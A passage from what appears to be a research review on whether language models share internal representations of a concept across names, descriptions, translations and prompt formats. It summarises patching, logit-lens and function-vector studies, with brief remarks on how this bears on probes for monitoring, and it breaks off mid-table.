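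Copying a single token's state is the better test of whether the model has condensed the description into one state. At half depth it has not, at least not in a form that the rest of the model can use. The gain over unrelated descriptions is at most 0.15 nats, which makes the name about 16% more probable, and the gain over the related object is zero or negative. At three-quarters depth, the gain over unrelated descriptions is 4.6 to 13.1 nats. There is also a gain over the related object, by a factor of about two in the two smaller models and about seventy in Phi-3-mini.

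Between the same two depths, the effect of copying the description's tokens falls steeply. The information seems to stay in the description's own tokens until about the middle of the network, after which attention gathers it at "called". This would also explain why, in Phi-3-mini, copying all the description tokens at three-quarters depth did no better than copying those of the related object. The details that single out the object had probably left the description tokens by then, since the single state at "called" still distinguished the two objects by 4.28 nats at the same layer. Cárdenas Piepereit instead takes this result to suggest that the states at that depth carry the category and not the individual object.

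Before running the main tests, Cárdenas Piepereit set a rule for success. Patching had to beat the main controls at some layer in the first three-quarters of the network, and at least one of the two read-outs had to work within two layers of that layer. All nine combinations of model and form passed, each meeting the read-out requirement through the similarity test and not the verbal read-out. Statistical significance alone was weak evidence here, because three combinations formally passed the patching part of the rule in layer 1 or 3, where the gain over other descriptions was below 0.02 nats.

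### When the model can't produce the name

The experiment's second question was whether the description and the paraphrase still lead to matching states when a model can't name the object from its description. This would be similar to how people with a word on the tip of their tongue know what they mean.

Cárdenas Piepereit looked for objects that a model failed to name but whose descriptions it chose correctly. Each model first tried to name all 200 objects, then chose a description for each name from four options, one of which described a closely related object. This produced 65 such objects for Qwen2-0.5B, 33 for SmolLM2-1.7B and 39 for Phi-3-mini. Cárdenas Piepereit then matched each one, where possible, with an object that the model could name and that was similar in familiarity, word frequency and description length.

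This test uses states averaged over the description's tokens, before any request for a name. The score is the reciprocal rank of an object's own paraphrase among all 200 paraphrases. Guessing would score about 0.03. Across all the objects, the three models scored 0.70, 0.84 and 0.86, compared with 0.26 to 0.33 for fixed word vectors. This is the study's strongest evidence that two wordings of one description produce similar states, and it doesn't involve the name.

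Whether the match survives a naming failure is less clear:

- **Phi-3-mini:** The objects it couldn't name scored 0.867 and their matched partners 0.833. The adjusted difference stayed within the margin that the study had set in advance, 0.3 standard deviations.
- **SmolLM2-1.7B:** The scores were 0.777 and 0.933, a statistically significant deficit. But the bootstrap interval for the adjusted difference ran from −1.40 to +0.14 standard deviations, which includes zero, and part of the deficit was already present in the fixed word vectors.
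- **Qwen2-0.5B:** It named only 30 objects, which left 15 matched pairs, too few for a conclusion.

When a model couldn't name an object, transplanting all the object's description tokens still favoured the right name, though by 1.5 to 2.5 nats less than for the matched objects. The similarity test found no significant difference between the groups. A state can evidently contain a good deal of information about a concept without that information reaching the output. This is encouraging for someone who monitors a model, since a probe may find a concept that the model would fail to name if asked.

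Three small models are weak evidence about models many times their size, and Phi-3-mini ran with its weights compressed to four bits. All the items are concrete nouns, so the results don't directly extend to abstract concepts such as HARM or DECEPTION. AI agents wrote the code as well as the descriptions and paraphrases, which may be more uniform than what people would write. However, the WordNet glosses, which people wrote, scored nearly as well. The study also did not train a probe on the names and test it on the descriptions, so it measures resemblance and causal effect but not whether a probe transfers from one to the other.

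### Why two ways of reading one state disagree

Small models can turn a state back into words if they get the right prompt, so model size alone probably doesn't explain why the verbal read-out failed. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, took the state at the last token of a name such as "Eiffel tower", inserted it at the bottom of the same model and had the model regenerate the full name from it. They used a *task vector*, a single learned vector that prompts the model to write out the name, instead of a written instruction, and did not change the model's weights.

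The best models regenerated up to 65% of the names exactly, most successfully from middle layers. The figure for random three-token sequences was 9%, so the ability is specific to meaningful units. A name's frequency in ordinary text mattered more than its length in tokens. Accuracy in one model rose from 64% to 93% when the original sentence was in its context and it could copy the name, so the last token's state often doesn't contain the whole name.

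Exact matching understates how well these results recover the concept. Morand and colleagues list "Rangoon" as a failure because it came back as "Yangon", but both names refer to the same city. They also tried a nickname, in the sentence "The City of Lights iconic landmark". The state at "Lights" came back as "City of Lights" at layer 6 of the model Phi-2 and as "Paris" at layers 26 and 32. However, this is a single example, and "City of Lights" is hardly a definition. Nobody has yet applied a trained task vector systematically to descriptions like those of Cárdenas Piepereit. Doing so would show whether the verbal read-out failed because of the states or because of the prompt.

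*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) gives a general reason for such disagreements. It compares methods for identifying which language a multilingual model uses internally, applying them to the same states. A geometric method fits a cloud of points to each language's states and checks which cloud a new state falls into. The other methods decode each state by passing it through the model's output stage and checking the language of the resulting words. In the middle and later layers, raw decoding systematically gave much more weight to English than the geometric method did. A state can lie near one language's states without being decodable as that language, or be decodable as a language whose states are not nearby.

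The similarity test measures how close two states are, while the logit lens and Patchscopes decode a state into words. A description's state may therefore be close to the right name's state well before the later layers can turn it into that name. A probe also relies on the geometry of the states, so a failure to decode the name is no reason to expect a probe to fail.

Verbal read-outs can also succeed for the wrong reason. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) shows that, for some tasks, the generated descriptions add nothing beyond what could be obtained from the original input text. When a state is transplanted into a new prompt, the model interpreting it still has layers left to process it. If the state held only a trace of the words "four strings, played with a bow", those layers might work out "violin". The read-out would then suggest that the state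 already represented "violin", even though the original run had not yet inferred it.

### Individuals picked out by description

Descriptions also pick out particular people and places. "The performer of *Imagine*" describes John Lennon. A model that completes "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is" with "Yoko Ono" has presumably identified him without reading or writing his name. Researchers call prompts like this two-hop questions because answering them requires two facts in sequence.

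Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for the unnamed person in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They built 82,020 questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and dropped those that a model could answer from half the question, such as "The spouse of *Imagine* is". They applied Patchscopes at the last token of the description, here "Imagine". The read-out produced the unnamed person's name in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and on whether it got the full question right. This happened mostly in early layers, on average between layers 5 and 12 in the models with 32 to 40 layers. The final answer became readable later, at the last token of the question.

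These rates differ greatly from the near-chance scores for objects, but much of the gap may come from the two studies' methods. Cárdenas Piepereit inserted each state at one place, in the same layer it came from, and checked one next-token prediction. Biran and colleagues tried every combination of source and target layer, sampled three continuations each time, and counted a case as a success if any of them worked. They also chose entities with many entries in Wikidata, and models tend to recall facts about such entities well. A state at the word "Imagine" probably contains some information about John Lennon even when the sentence doesn't mention the performer, so a stricter test would compare that state with one from a sentence that does.

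The result of Biran and colleagues' second experiment is harder to explain in another way. They took questions that a model got wrong even though it knew both facts separately. They suspected that the model identified the person too late, after the layers that store facts about people had already run. So they copied the state from a later layer back into an earlier layer at the same token and let the model continue, which gave it a second pass through the layers in between. This repaired 32% to 66% of the errors, counting an error as repaired if any pair of layers worked. A model with 32 layers has nearly 500 such pairs, so the figure shows what is possible and not what a practical method would achieve, which is how Biran and colleagues present it.

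If they are right, whether the two states are the same depends on the layer. The model can represent a named person almost from the first layers, but it needs some layers of processing to represent a person from a description. A probe trained on names at an early layer might therefore miss people whom the text only describes, even if the two states look alike in later layers.

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined this mismatch in a network small enough to study completely. They trained an eight-layer model from scratch on 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 invented entities, along with many two-hop questions. Different facts could lead to the same entity, just as "the performer of *Imagine*" and "the husband of Yoko Ono" both lead to John Lennon. The researchers replaced the layer 5 state produced by one description of an entity with the state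 produced by another description of the same entity. Early in training, this usually made the answer wrong. Later, the states became interchangeable and the swap stopped causing errors, at about the time the model began to answer new two-hop questions correctly.

But descriptions and names did not match across layers. The cosine similarity between the described entity's state at layer 5 and the named entity's state at layer 1 was −0.003, effectively zero. As a result, if a fact about a named entity had appeared in training only on its own, the model could not retrieve it when a description led to the same entity. Zhang and colleagues then made the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, so that the weights that had learned facts about named entities would also process described ones. The cosine similarity rose to 0.81, and accuracy on questions whose second fact had appeared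 only on its own rose from near chance to between 84% and 97%. With real facts in ordinary English, accuracy reached 62% to 79%.

So two descriptions can converge on a common state that differs from the name's, and ordinary training doesn't necessarily remove the difference. However, the low cosine is between a state at layer 5 and one at layer 1, so it doesn't measure how similar the two are at the same depth, where Cárdenas Piepereit found them to be similar.

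Larger models don't always take the intermediate step. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Patchscopes to questions with up to four hops. On two-hop questions, they saw the order that Biran and colleagues had reported. On four-hop questions that Llama3-8B answered correctly, the final answer was first readable at layer 4.2 on average, before the first unnamed entity at layer 5.6. They conclude that the model recalls likely answers directly from the wording of the whole question while also working through the chain. A correct answer therefore doesn't prove that the description led to the entity's state, much as a correct word in a reverse-dictionary test doesn't prove a shared state.

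Researchers have tried to rule out such shortcuts by choosing the facts more carefully. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, left out questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, taught models invented facts. Without writing out their reasoning, the models couldn't combine two invented facts, but they could combine an invented fact with a real one.

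More recent models are much better at this. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, wrote new questions about real facts and required models to answer immediately. GPT-4, from 2023, got 9.7% of the two-hop questions right, while Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, got 60% of them and 34% of the three-hop questions. Gemini's two-hop score was 60% with meaningless filler tokens after the question, which presumably gave it more room to compute, and 46% without them. Greenblatt left out questions that used phrases like "the 17th US president", because people introduce Andrew Johnson that way so often that a model can treat the phrase almost as his name. Whether a phrase works as a name or a description thus depends partly on how often people use it, and a study that uses stock phrases as descriptions will find more convergence than one that writes new ones.

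A perfect match between the two states would also be undesirable. Someone may want to meet Yuri Gagarin but have no interest in meeting the first person in space, because she doesn't know they are the same man. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) uses this example to show that a name and a description of the same person can stop being interchangeable after verbs such as "want" and "believe". A model whose states for the two were identical at every layer could not follow the sentence about Gagarin.

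## Translations: one concept in several languages

A definition is longer than a name, has its own grammar, and is likely to be followed by a different kind of text, so any of these could explain a difference between the model's states for the two. Comparing a name with its translations removes most of these differences. "Cloud", the French *nuage* and the German *Wolke* are all nouns that fit the same place in a prompt. They mean nearly the same thing but are made of different tokens, so whatever their states share is unlikely to come from spelling.

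Comparing translations is also an easier test than comparing a name with a definition, because the translations are all names. A model could represent CLOUD identically in every language and still represent the definition "a white mass of droplets in the sky" differently.

### Language first, then concept

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used activation patching in *Separating Tongue from Thought* to find out when a model selects a concept and when it selects a language. Their main model was the 32-layer Llama 2 7B. Each prompt listed five words in one language with their translations into another, then gave a sixth word and ended with the opening quotation mark of its translation.

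The experiment used two such prompts at a time. In their example, the source prompt asks for BOOK to be translated from German to Italian, and the target prompt asks for LEMON to be translated from French to Chinese. The researchers copied the state at the final quotation mark of the source prompt into the same place in the target prompt, one layer at a time, and measured which answer became likely. They counted every translation listed in BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary, by the probability of its first token. Over 200 pairs of prompts, the answer depended on the layer:

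| Layer of the transplant | Likely answer | Concept comes from | Language comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "lemon" in Chinese | target prompt | target prompt |
| 12 to about 16 | "lemon" in Italian | target prompt | source prompt |
| About 16 to 31 | "book" in Italian | source prompt | source prompt |

The Italian word for "lemon" isn't the correct answer to either prompt. The model produces it because, by layer 12, the copied state determines that the answer will be in Italian but doesn't yet contain BOOK. The remaining layers get the concept from the French word in the target prompt and express it in Italian. A few layers later, the copied state contains BOOK as well.

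Before layer 12, the quotation mark's state seems to mark only where a translation should go and to contain no information about the translation itself. Dumas and colleagues replaced it with the state from a prompt that paired random words in random languages, and up to layer 11 this did not make the answer worse.

The order is less distinct in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B. The middle stage is weaker in these models, which suggests that the language and the concept appear in overlapping layers.

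### Averaging a concept over languages

Two accounts fit these results. In the first, the state for a concept C in language ℓ is a sum of independent parts:

z(C, ℓ) = z_C + z_ℓ

The first account matches the toy model, which adds a concept part and a form part with no interaction between them. In the second account, concept and language are entangled. The language model has separate German and French versions of BOOK, and it translates using a different mapping for each pair of languages.

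Under both accounts, copying a concept at the right token should move it from one prompt to another. Dumas and colleagues therefore copied the states at the last token of the German word to the last token of the French word, from a given layer upwards. The model then expressed the source concept in the target language, giving the Chinese word for "book". This worked when the copying started at any layer up to 15. After that, the final quotation mark no longer received information from the word.

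To tell the accounts apart, they replaced the single state with an average over k = 5 prompts about the same concept, each with a different pair of languages. If the first account is right, the average is

(1/k) Σ z(C, ℓ_i) = z_C + (1/k) Σ z_(ℓ_i)

If the first account is right, averaging leaves the concept part unchanged and blends only the language parts. If the second account is right, the average mixes five different vectors. None of the model's mappings between particular languages would fit that mixture, so the model should become less likely to give the right answer.

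Averaging across languages made the correct translation more likely. Dumas and colleagues found the same effect in the other models they tested, including the much larger Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B, a model built to be multilingual. Averaging five different German-to-Italian prompts for the same word didn't help, so the gain came from the variety of languages. They compare it to a majority vote, in which languages where the model processes the word well make up for those where it doesn't.

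The choice of languages in the main experiment weakens this a little. The five input languages were German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and the answer was also in Chinese, so one of the five averaged states came from the word the model had to produce. A later study, described below, avoids this overlap.

The averaging test is also weaker evidence for a common direction than it may appear. In the altered toy model, HARM has the states (3, 4, 0) and (2, 0, 5), and the two forms share no concept direction. The average of the two states is (2.5, 2, 2.5), which sums to 7. This is above the toy model's threshold of 6, so it still outputs "harm". In general, if a model scores states with a single dot product and every state passes the threshold, their average passes too. The later layers of a real network are more complicated, so the average could have failed there. Its success shows that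 the model can use an average of several languages' states, but it doesn't show that a probe trained on English names would work on Chinese ones.

### Definitions written from a transplanted state

Dumas and colleagues also tested whether the model could define a concept from an averaged state. The new target prompt listed words with short definitions, such as "apple" with "Fruit with red or yellow or green skin", and ended with a word still to be defined. They replaced the states at that word's last token, in every layer, with averages for a different concept, then let the model continue the prompt.

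To score the result, a separate program converted each definition into a vector, and the researchers measured how similar it was to the average vector of BabelNet's definitions of the concept. They compared the transplant with four alternatives:

- **A BabelNet definition**, scored against the remaining ones.
- **Ordinary prompting**, where the model defined the word without any transplant.
- **A foreign word**, written into the prompt in place of the word to be defined.
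- **The word itself**, offered as its own definition.

In English, Chinese and French, the definitions from averaged states scored about as well as those from ordinary prompting, or slightly better. For comparison, the researchers also measured how similar each definition was to those of the dataset's other concepts. That comparison is lenient, like the one with unrelated objects in Cárdenas Piepereit's experiment.

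Some of the source states in this experiment come from what the paper calls definition prompts, but the researchers read them at the word, before the model has seen any definition of it. These states worked about as well as states from translation prompts, which suggests that the model represents a name similarly whether it is about to translate the word or define it. The experiment doesn't compare names with definitions. That would require taking the state after the model has read a definition, such as at the end of "Fruit with red or yellow or green skin", and putting it where a name should be.

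### When shared concepts appear during training

A finished model doesn't show whether it first learned a separate concept for each language and merged them later. In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) repeated the averaging experiment on 26 snapshots of EuroLLM-1.7B, a small European model, saved during its training on four trillion tokens. They drew 398 nouns from a human-translated list that includes both abstract and picturable words, and combined them into 256 pairs of concepts. They also scored whole words, because the first token alone can't distinguish "organ" from "organizer".

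For each pair, they compared the model's own translation of a concept with three kinds of transplant:

- **Many languages.** The state was an average over many language pairs, 42 of them when the task was to translate from French into English. None of these involved English or either language of the target prompt, so the answer's own language couldn't help.
- **English copying.** The state came from a prompt that only asked the model to repeat an English word.
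- **Same languages.** The source prompt used the same pair of languages as the target prompt.

From early in training, the many-language average did as well as the model's own translation or better for most language pairs. The states from English copying did slightly better than the average at first when the answer was in English. When the answer was in Chinese or Russian, they did no better than the average and sometimes worse. If the model had learned English concepts first and only later made them common to all languages, the English states should have worked well long before the average did. Körner and colleagues conclude that the model does not learn language-specific concepts long before shared ones.

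Languages differ in how well they connect to the shared concepts. The transplant helped most when the answer was in English, less when it was in Chinese, and least when it was in Russian. Results were worse for rare nouns than for common ones. For the rarest nouns in French and Spanish, the model made more mistakes with the transplant than without it.

Native speakers also labeled the answers and found more near misses than plainly wrong ones. The model might give "dress" for SKIRT, "drink" for LIQUOR or "arrow" for ARCHER, so the averaged state held much of the meaning even when it didn't lead to the right word.

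Some of the apparent improvement came from the model choosing a different sense of an ambiguous word, not from better translation. The French *avocat* means both "lawyer" and "avocado". Without a transplant, the model could answer "avocado", and with one it answered "attorney", the translation on the list. Likewise, it changed its answer for the Spanish *mañana* from "morning" to "tomorrow". Few languages use a single word for both senses, so averaging tends to leave only the sense that most of them share. The transplant also stopped the model from copying the French *tour* into English, and it answered "tower" instead. Part of the gain that Dumas and colleagues found may have the same explanation.

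The training data clearly matter. In the last tenth of EuroLLM's training, the developers added texts translated directly among many languages instead of mainly to and from English, and translation improved, especially for languages with less data. OLMo-2 7B, which was trained on a corpus meant to be English, also shows some sharing across languages, but in that model, states from English copying generally worked better than states averaged over many languages.

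In *Translated Summary Conditioning for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Wang, Vawda and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on English documents, each preceded by a one-sentence summary in another language. They applied the same patching test to their Japanese, Hindi and Bengali models and found that concepts matched more closely across languages than in models trained on the same summaries as separate documents. A model therefore learns more of a shared representation when the same content appears in both languages within one document.

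### Whether the model passes through English

Since English dominates most training data, the shared representation might simply be English. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, tested this on Llama 2, whose training text was about 90% English. They gave it translation prompts like those above and used the logit lens to read a next word from every layer. When the 70-billion-parameter version translated into Chinese, the logit lens found no relevant word in the first 40 of its 80 layers. In layers 41 to 70, the English word was more likely than the Chinese one, for example "flower" when translating the French *fleur* into the Chinese 花. The Chinese word became more likely only in the last ten layers.

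Wendler and colleagues also measured how much of each state lies along the vectors the model uses to score output words. This share was low throughout the English stage, so most of the state pointed in directions that the logit lens can't read. The share rose only when the Chinese word replaced the English one. They suggest that the middle layers contain concepts rather than words, and that these concepts lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones because the model has seen much more English. They did not conclude that the model translates into English and then out of it.

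*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) extended this idea beyond single words. The term "semantic hub" comes from a neuroscience theory in which one brain region combines information from the different senses. In 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences, translations had more similar states than unrelated sentences did, especially in the middle layers. The logit lens showed a bias towards English in models trained mostly on English, and towards Chinese in Baichuan-2, which was trained mostly on Chinese. It showed no bias towards any language in BLOOM, whose training data were more balanced, and the nearest tokens were mostly symbols without a clear meaning. Translations still had similar states in BLOOM, so a model can have a shared space without using one language as a pivot.

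Wu and colleagues found the same kind of similarity between other forms. The states for "5+3" were closer to those for "two plus six" than to those for sums with a different value. A sentence such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" was closer to a logical formula with the same meaning than to one with the two names swapped, though BLOOM did little better than chance on this comparison. The control matters for a concept like DECEPTION because the two formulas contain the same names and differ only in who sells to whom.

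Their steering experiment comes closest to testing whether a direction found in one language works in another. They subtracted the state for the English word "Bad" from the state for "Good" and added the difference to Llama 3 while it continued Spanish or Chinese text. This changed the sentiment about as effectively as using *bueno* and *malo* for the Spanish text or the Chinese equivalents for the Chinese text. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) reports that steering vectors made in English work better than ones made in the language of the text. But neither experiment involved training a probe in one language and testing it in another.

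The English pivot may be produced or exaggerated by the logit lens. Bayazit and colleagues found more English when they decoded a state into words than when they checked which language's states it lay near. They also tried the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens that first learns to convert a middle state into the final one, and it shifted most of the probability from English to the language of the task. Wendler and colleagues had avoided the tuned lens because a tool that learns to predict the final Chinese word will tend to hide any English stage. Bayazit and colleagues can't say which read-out is right, because there is no independent record of what language a model works in.

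However, the English signal isn't purely an artefact. When Bayazit and colleagues applied the logit lens to translation between languages other than English, they found a good deal of English in Llama 2, less in Aya 23 and even less in Apertus, the most multilingual of the three. These differences would be hard to explain if the tool alone produced the signal. The objection also doesn't apply to the transplants of Dumas and colleagues, which don't depend on decoding a middle layer. Bayazit and colleagues didn't examine experiments of that kind.

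Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, studied the question of English by transplanting states between runs of a model. They used texts that the model translates well in one direction and badly in another, and copied the last token's state from the good run into the bad one. As a control, they copied a state from a good run on a different text. Any effect of the control can't depend on the meaning of the text being translated.

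In Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer model from Google, copying in a state from a run that was translating into English switched the output to English from about layer 15 or 16. A state from an unrelated text worked equally well. The meaning of the source text began to matter at layer 17. On multiple-choice reading questions, copying the state for the same question in a language where the model had answered correctly gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. With states from other questions, accuracy stayed near the 25% expected from guessing. Switching the output to most other languages became possible only around layers 22 to 24 and often failed, with Swedish replacing Norwegian in 12% of cases. Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed these three stages in the same order but at different layers, though the first two were harder to separate in Llama.

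This complicates the finding that Llama 2 settled on the language before the concept. These newer models default to English first, then settle on the content, and often choose the output language last. The two results may be compatible, because Qian and Scherrer found that some widely used languages in the Latin alphabet behave like English, and Dumas and colleagues' source language was Italian.

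The transplants also show that the early English signal affects what the model writes, so it can't be only a product of the logit lens. But the model could tend to *answer* in English without representing LEMON through the word "lemon". For a probe, it matters less which language the model's representations are closest to than whether the direction from one concept to another is the same in every language.

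### Concepts that don't translate neatly

Translation keeps meaning fixed only where languages draw the same distinctions. Dumas and colleagues used simple nouns that are easy to picture. They note that they didn't test concepts specific to one language, such as the German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods and close to nature. Körner and colleagues included abstract nouns but no verbs or adjectives. None of these studies tested a phrase like "to mislead" as a concept in its own right.

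*Translating the Untranslatable* (2026) distinguishes words for things that another culture doesn't have from words whose apparent translations lose some detail. Chinese, for example, has several words for "uncle", depending on how he is related. An average over languages might keep UNCLE but lose these distinctions. Grammar can cause similar problems. *Language Unalignability* (2026) argues that honorifics, which mark respect, and evidentials, which mark how a speaker knows something, get their meaning from the situations in which people use them. It therefore proposes comparing the whole cloud of states that a word produces across many sentences, rather than one state per word. So far this is only a proposal, and the paper only hypothesizes that such concepts take up more dimensions in languages whose grammar requires them.

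Moral words are probably harder to translate than words for LEMON but easier than *Waldeinsamkeit*. The Spanish *engañar* means "to deceive", but it can also mean "to cheat on a partner". A detector built from many languages' words for deception might be less tied to English and still miss some of what Spanish speakers mean, for the same reason that averaging turned *mañana* into "tomorrow". Experiments on harm and refusal across languages, covered with the evidence on harm, test such concepts more directly.

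## Instructions, examples and question formats: one task presented in different ways

Dumas and colleagues got Llama 2 to translate a word by first showing it five other words with their translations. They could instead have written an instruction, such as "Translate this word into Chinese". An instruction defines a task while examples only illustrate it, much as one can define a concept or list some of its instances.

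The two prompts share a relation between words, and a relation is also a concept. A prompt can name ANTONYM ("The antonym of push is"), define it ("Provide a word that is the semantic opposite") or show it with examples ("narrow: wide; avoid: confront; push:"). All three can use the same word and have the same right answer, so a difference between the resulting states can't come from the model preparing to write a different word.

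Examples specify a relation less precisely than a definition does. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried the prompt "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:". They meant the relation between a product and its producer, so the right answer is "Dodge". But North Korea is also the country that the Hwasong-6 missile comes from, and the model answered "America". They also found that Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy in giving antonyms for one set of words varied by up to a factor of four depending on how the prompt was worded. Each form of prompt may produce its own internal representation of the task, or all forms may produce the same one at different strengths.

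### Function vectors

A function vector is a single vector that makes a model carry out a task when added to the model's residual stream. Todd and colleagues introduced the method in 2024 for tasks shown by examples. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to tasks given as instructions.

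The original method starts from prompts with ten examples that the model answers correctly. For each attention head, the experimenter averages the head's output at the last token over these prompts. Call this average ā_(ℓj) for head j in layer ℓ. The experimenter then shuffles the answers within the examples, so that "Japan" might come with "Santiago" and the prompt no longer reveals the task. The head's causal effect is the increase in the probability of the right answer y when its average output replaces its actual output in the shuffled prompt p:

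effect(ℓj) = P(y | p, with ā_(ℓj) in place of the head's output) − P(y | p)

After averaging the effects over many prompts and tasks, the experimenter keeps the heads with the largest ones, usually 20. The function vector for a task is the sum of those heads' average outputs on that task:

v = Σ ā_(ℓj), over the selected heads

To test the vector, the experimenter adds it about a third of the way up the network while the model processes a prompt that doesn't convey the task, such as "Q: Egypt A:". If the vector represents CAPITAL in a form the model can use, the answer should be "Cairo".

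These heads do much of the work in ordinary use. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, removed heads from 12 models and found that learning from examples depends mainly on the heads behind function vectors, especially in larger models. A close relative is the task vector, which researchers take directly from the residual stream without selecting heads first, as *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) explains. (Morand and colleagues used the same term for a vector that they trained.)

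### Vectors from instructions

Davidson and colleagues built function vectors from both forms for 50 datasets, which included antonyms, translations, capitals and simple operations on letters. A large Llama model wrote the instructions after seeing examples of each task. An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so they needed another way to hide the task. They replaced each instruction with text of similar length that was about as probable according to the model. For "Create an opposing term", the replacements included:

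- **Sampled tokens:** "Success bearings line example"
- **Text from Wikipedia:** "The adult cattle egret"
- **An instruction for another task:** "Provide the plural version"

The choice made little difference to which heads came out on top, so they averaged over all three.

In the best models, the resulting vectors raised accuracy on bare queries from below 20% to above 50%. But the instruction and example vectors came mostly from different heads. The top 20 heads for each included 7 in common in the Llama 3.2 3B models and 4 in the Llama 3.1 8B models. Two random lists of 20 would share fewer than one head on average, since these models have 672 and 1,024 heads respectively. The top 20 example heads also had two to five times the average effect of the top 20 instruction heads. An instruction probably acts through more heads, each with a smaller effect, so a list of 20 would leave out more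 of them.

*Causal Head Gating* (2025) supports the separation with a test that switches heads off. The researchers looked for heads whose removal disrupted five tasks when they were presented in one form, instructions or examples, but not in the other. They then removed the same heads on a sixth task, forming plurals. Removing the heads selected for instructions cut accuracy from 98% to 0% with instructions but only to 92% with examples. Removing those selected for examples cut accuracy to 0% with examples but also to 21% with instructions, so the separation was much less clean in this direction. The instruction prompts also contained one example, which may account for some of the drop to 21%.

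Davidson and colleagues selected attention heads using one type of prompt, either instructions or examples, and averaged those heads' outputs over prompts of the other type. Accuracy always fell, but it usually fell less when the heads were selected using instructions and the outputs came from examples than the other way round. The researchers infer that models follow instructions partly through heads that have a minor role in learning from examples, and that learning from examples is the more basic ability.

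The heads' causal effects support this less well. The instruction heads do have a larger effect in example prompts than the example heads have in instruction prompts. But the example heads also have a much larger effect in example prompts than the instruction heads have in instruction prompts. Relative to these effects, the example heads carry over better. They have 28% to 50% of the instruction heads' effect in instruction prompts, while the instruction heads have only 16% to 25% of the example heads' effect in example prompts.

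Adding both vectors at once gave better results than adding either alone in three of the four main models. Adding the same vector twice sometimes worked just as well, so part of the gain must come from moving further in a useful direction rather than from each vector containing something the other lacks.

Instruction vectors also worked much better in models that had gone through post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions. Example vectors worked well even without it. In the OLMo-2 family, instruction vectors improved after fine-tuning on model answers and again after training on preferences. Post-training did not seem to change the example heads. A developer who checks a detector on one form before a round of post-training might therefore have to check the other form afterwards.

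### Heads that put the task into words

Davidson and colleagues didn't find a common representation using function vectors, but they point out that one may still exist. Yang and colleagues found a common representation in other attention heads. They passed each head's output through the logit lens, and some outputs translated into words for the task itself. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one head in layer 13 gave "opposite" and "reverse" both for "The antonym of push is" and for a list of antonym pairs. They named such heads lexical task heads. Across 17 tasks, an average of 73% of these heads were the same for instructions and examples.

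The heads' outputs also affect the answer. Yang and colleagues averaged these outputs over prompts that used either instructions or examples, scaled up the average and inserted it into a prompt that doesn't specify the task, such as "Japan:". The two averages raised accuracy by similar amounts. An average from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect. The intervention recovered between 10% and 90% of the model's normal performance, depending on the task.

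So part of a model can be common to both forms and still help produce the answer. But the criterion for these heads was lenient: in at least 10% of the prompts, one of the head's top ten words had to be on a list for the task. The method also detects only heads whose output translates into words, and all the tasks had simple names. The lexical task heads were largely different from the function-vector heads, so this result is consistent with the small overlap that Davidson and colleagues found.

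The lexical task heads also help explain why some prompts fail. Prompts that led to the right answer activated more of these heads, and more strongly. Scaling up the heads' output corrected some of the failures. In ambiguous prompts like the one about the Bluesmobile, the heads for the intended relation were weaker and those for the competing relation were stronger. This supports the idea that different ways of presenting a task differ partly in how strongly they activate the same representation. A detector with a fixed threshold could then miss a weakly expressed concept even if the detector uses the right direction.

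### One relation in three formats

Opiełka and colleagues always used examples to convey the task, and varied the format of the question. They tested seven relations: antonyms, synonyms, categories, causes and effects, translations, past tenses and plurals. Each relation came in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language (mainly French) and multiple choice in English. They gave 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format, 1,050 in total, to the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 and the 7B and 72B versions of Qwen 2.5.

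The function vectors clustered by question type. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors for different relations had an average cosine of 0.90 when they came from the same type of question. For a single relation, the vectors from open questions and from multiple choice were nearly orthogonal. Measured by cosine, the vector for ANTONYM in an open question is therefore much closer to the vector for PLURAL in an open question than to the vector for ANTONYM in multiple choice.

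To test whether the vectors grouped by format only because multiple choice normally requires a letter as the answer, the group also had the model write out the chosen word. The vectors still grouped by format. Even the three heads that ranked among the top ten for all three formats produced nearly orthogonal outputs for open questions and multiple choice. Two formats can therefore rely on the same head and get different vectors from it, so the number of heads they share doesn't measure how similar their representations are.

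Opiełka and colleagues looked for what stays the same across formats by giving each attention head a representational similarity analysis (RSA) score for how strongly its outputs group by relation. They summed the outputs of the top-scoring heads and called the sum a concept vector. Concept vectors grouped mainly by relation, whatever the format, but they kept some trace of the format. Vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.55.

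The top-ranked heads for the two kinds of vector are almost entirely different. The last column below gives the expected overlap between two random lists of 100 heads.

| Model | In both top 5s | In both top 20s | In both top 100s | Chance, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
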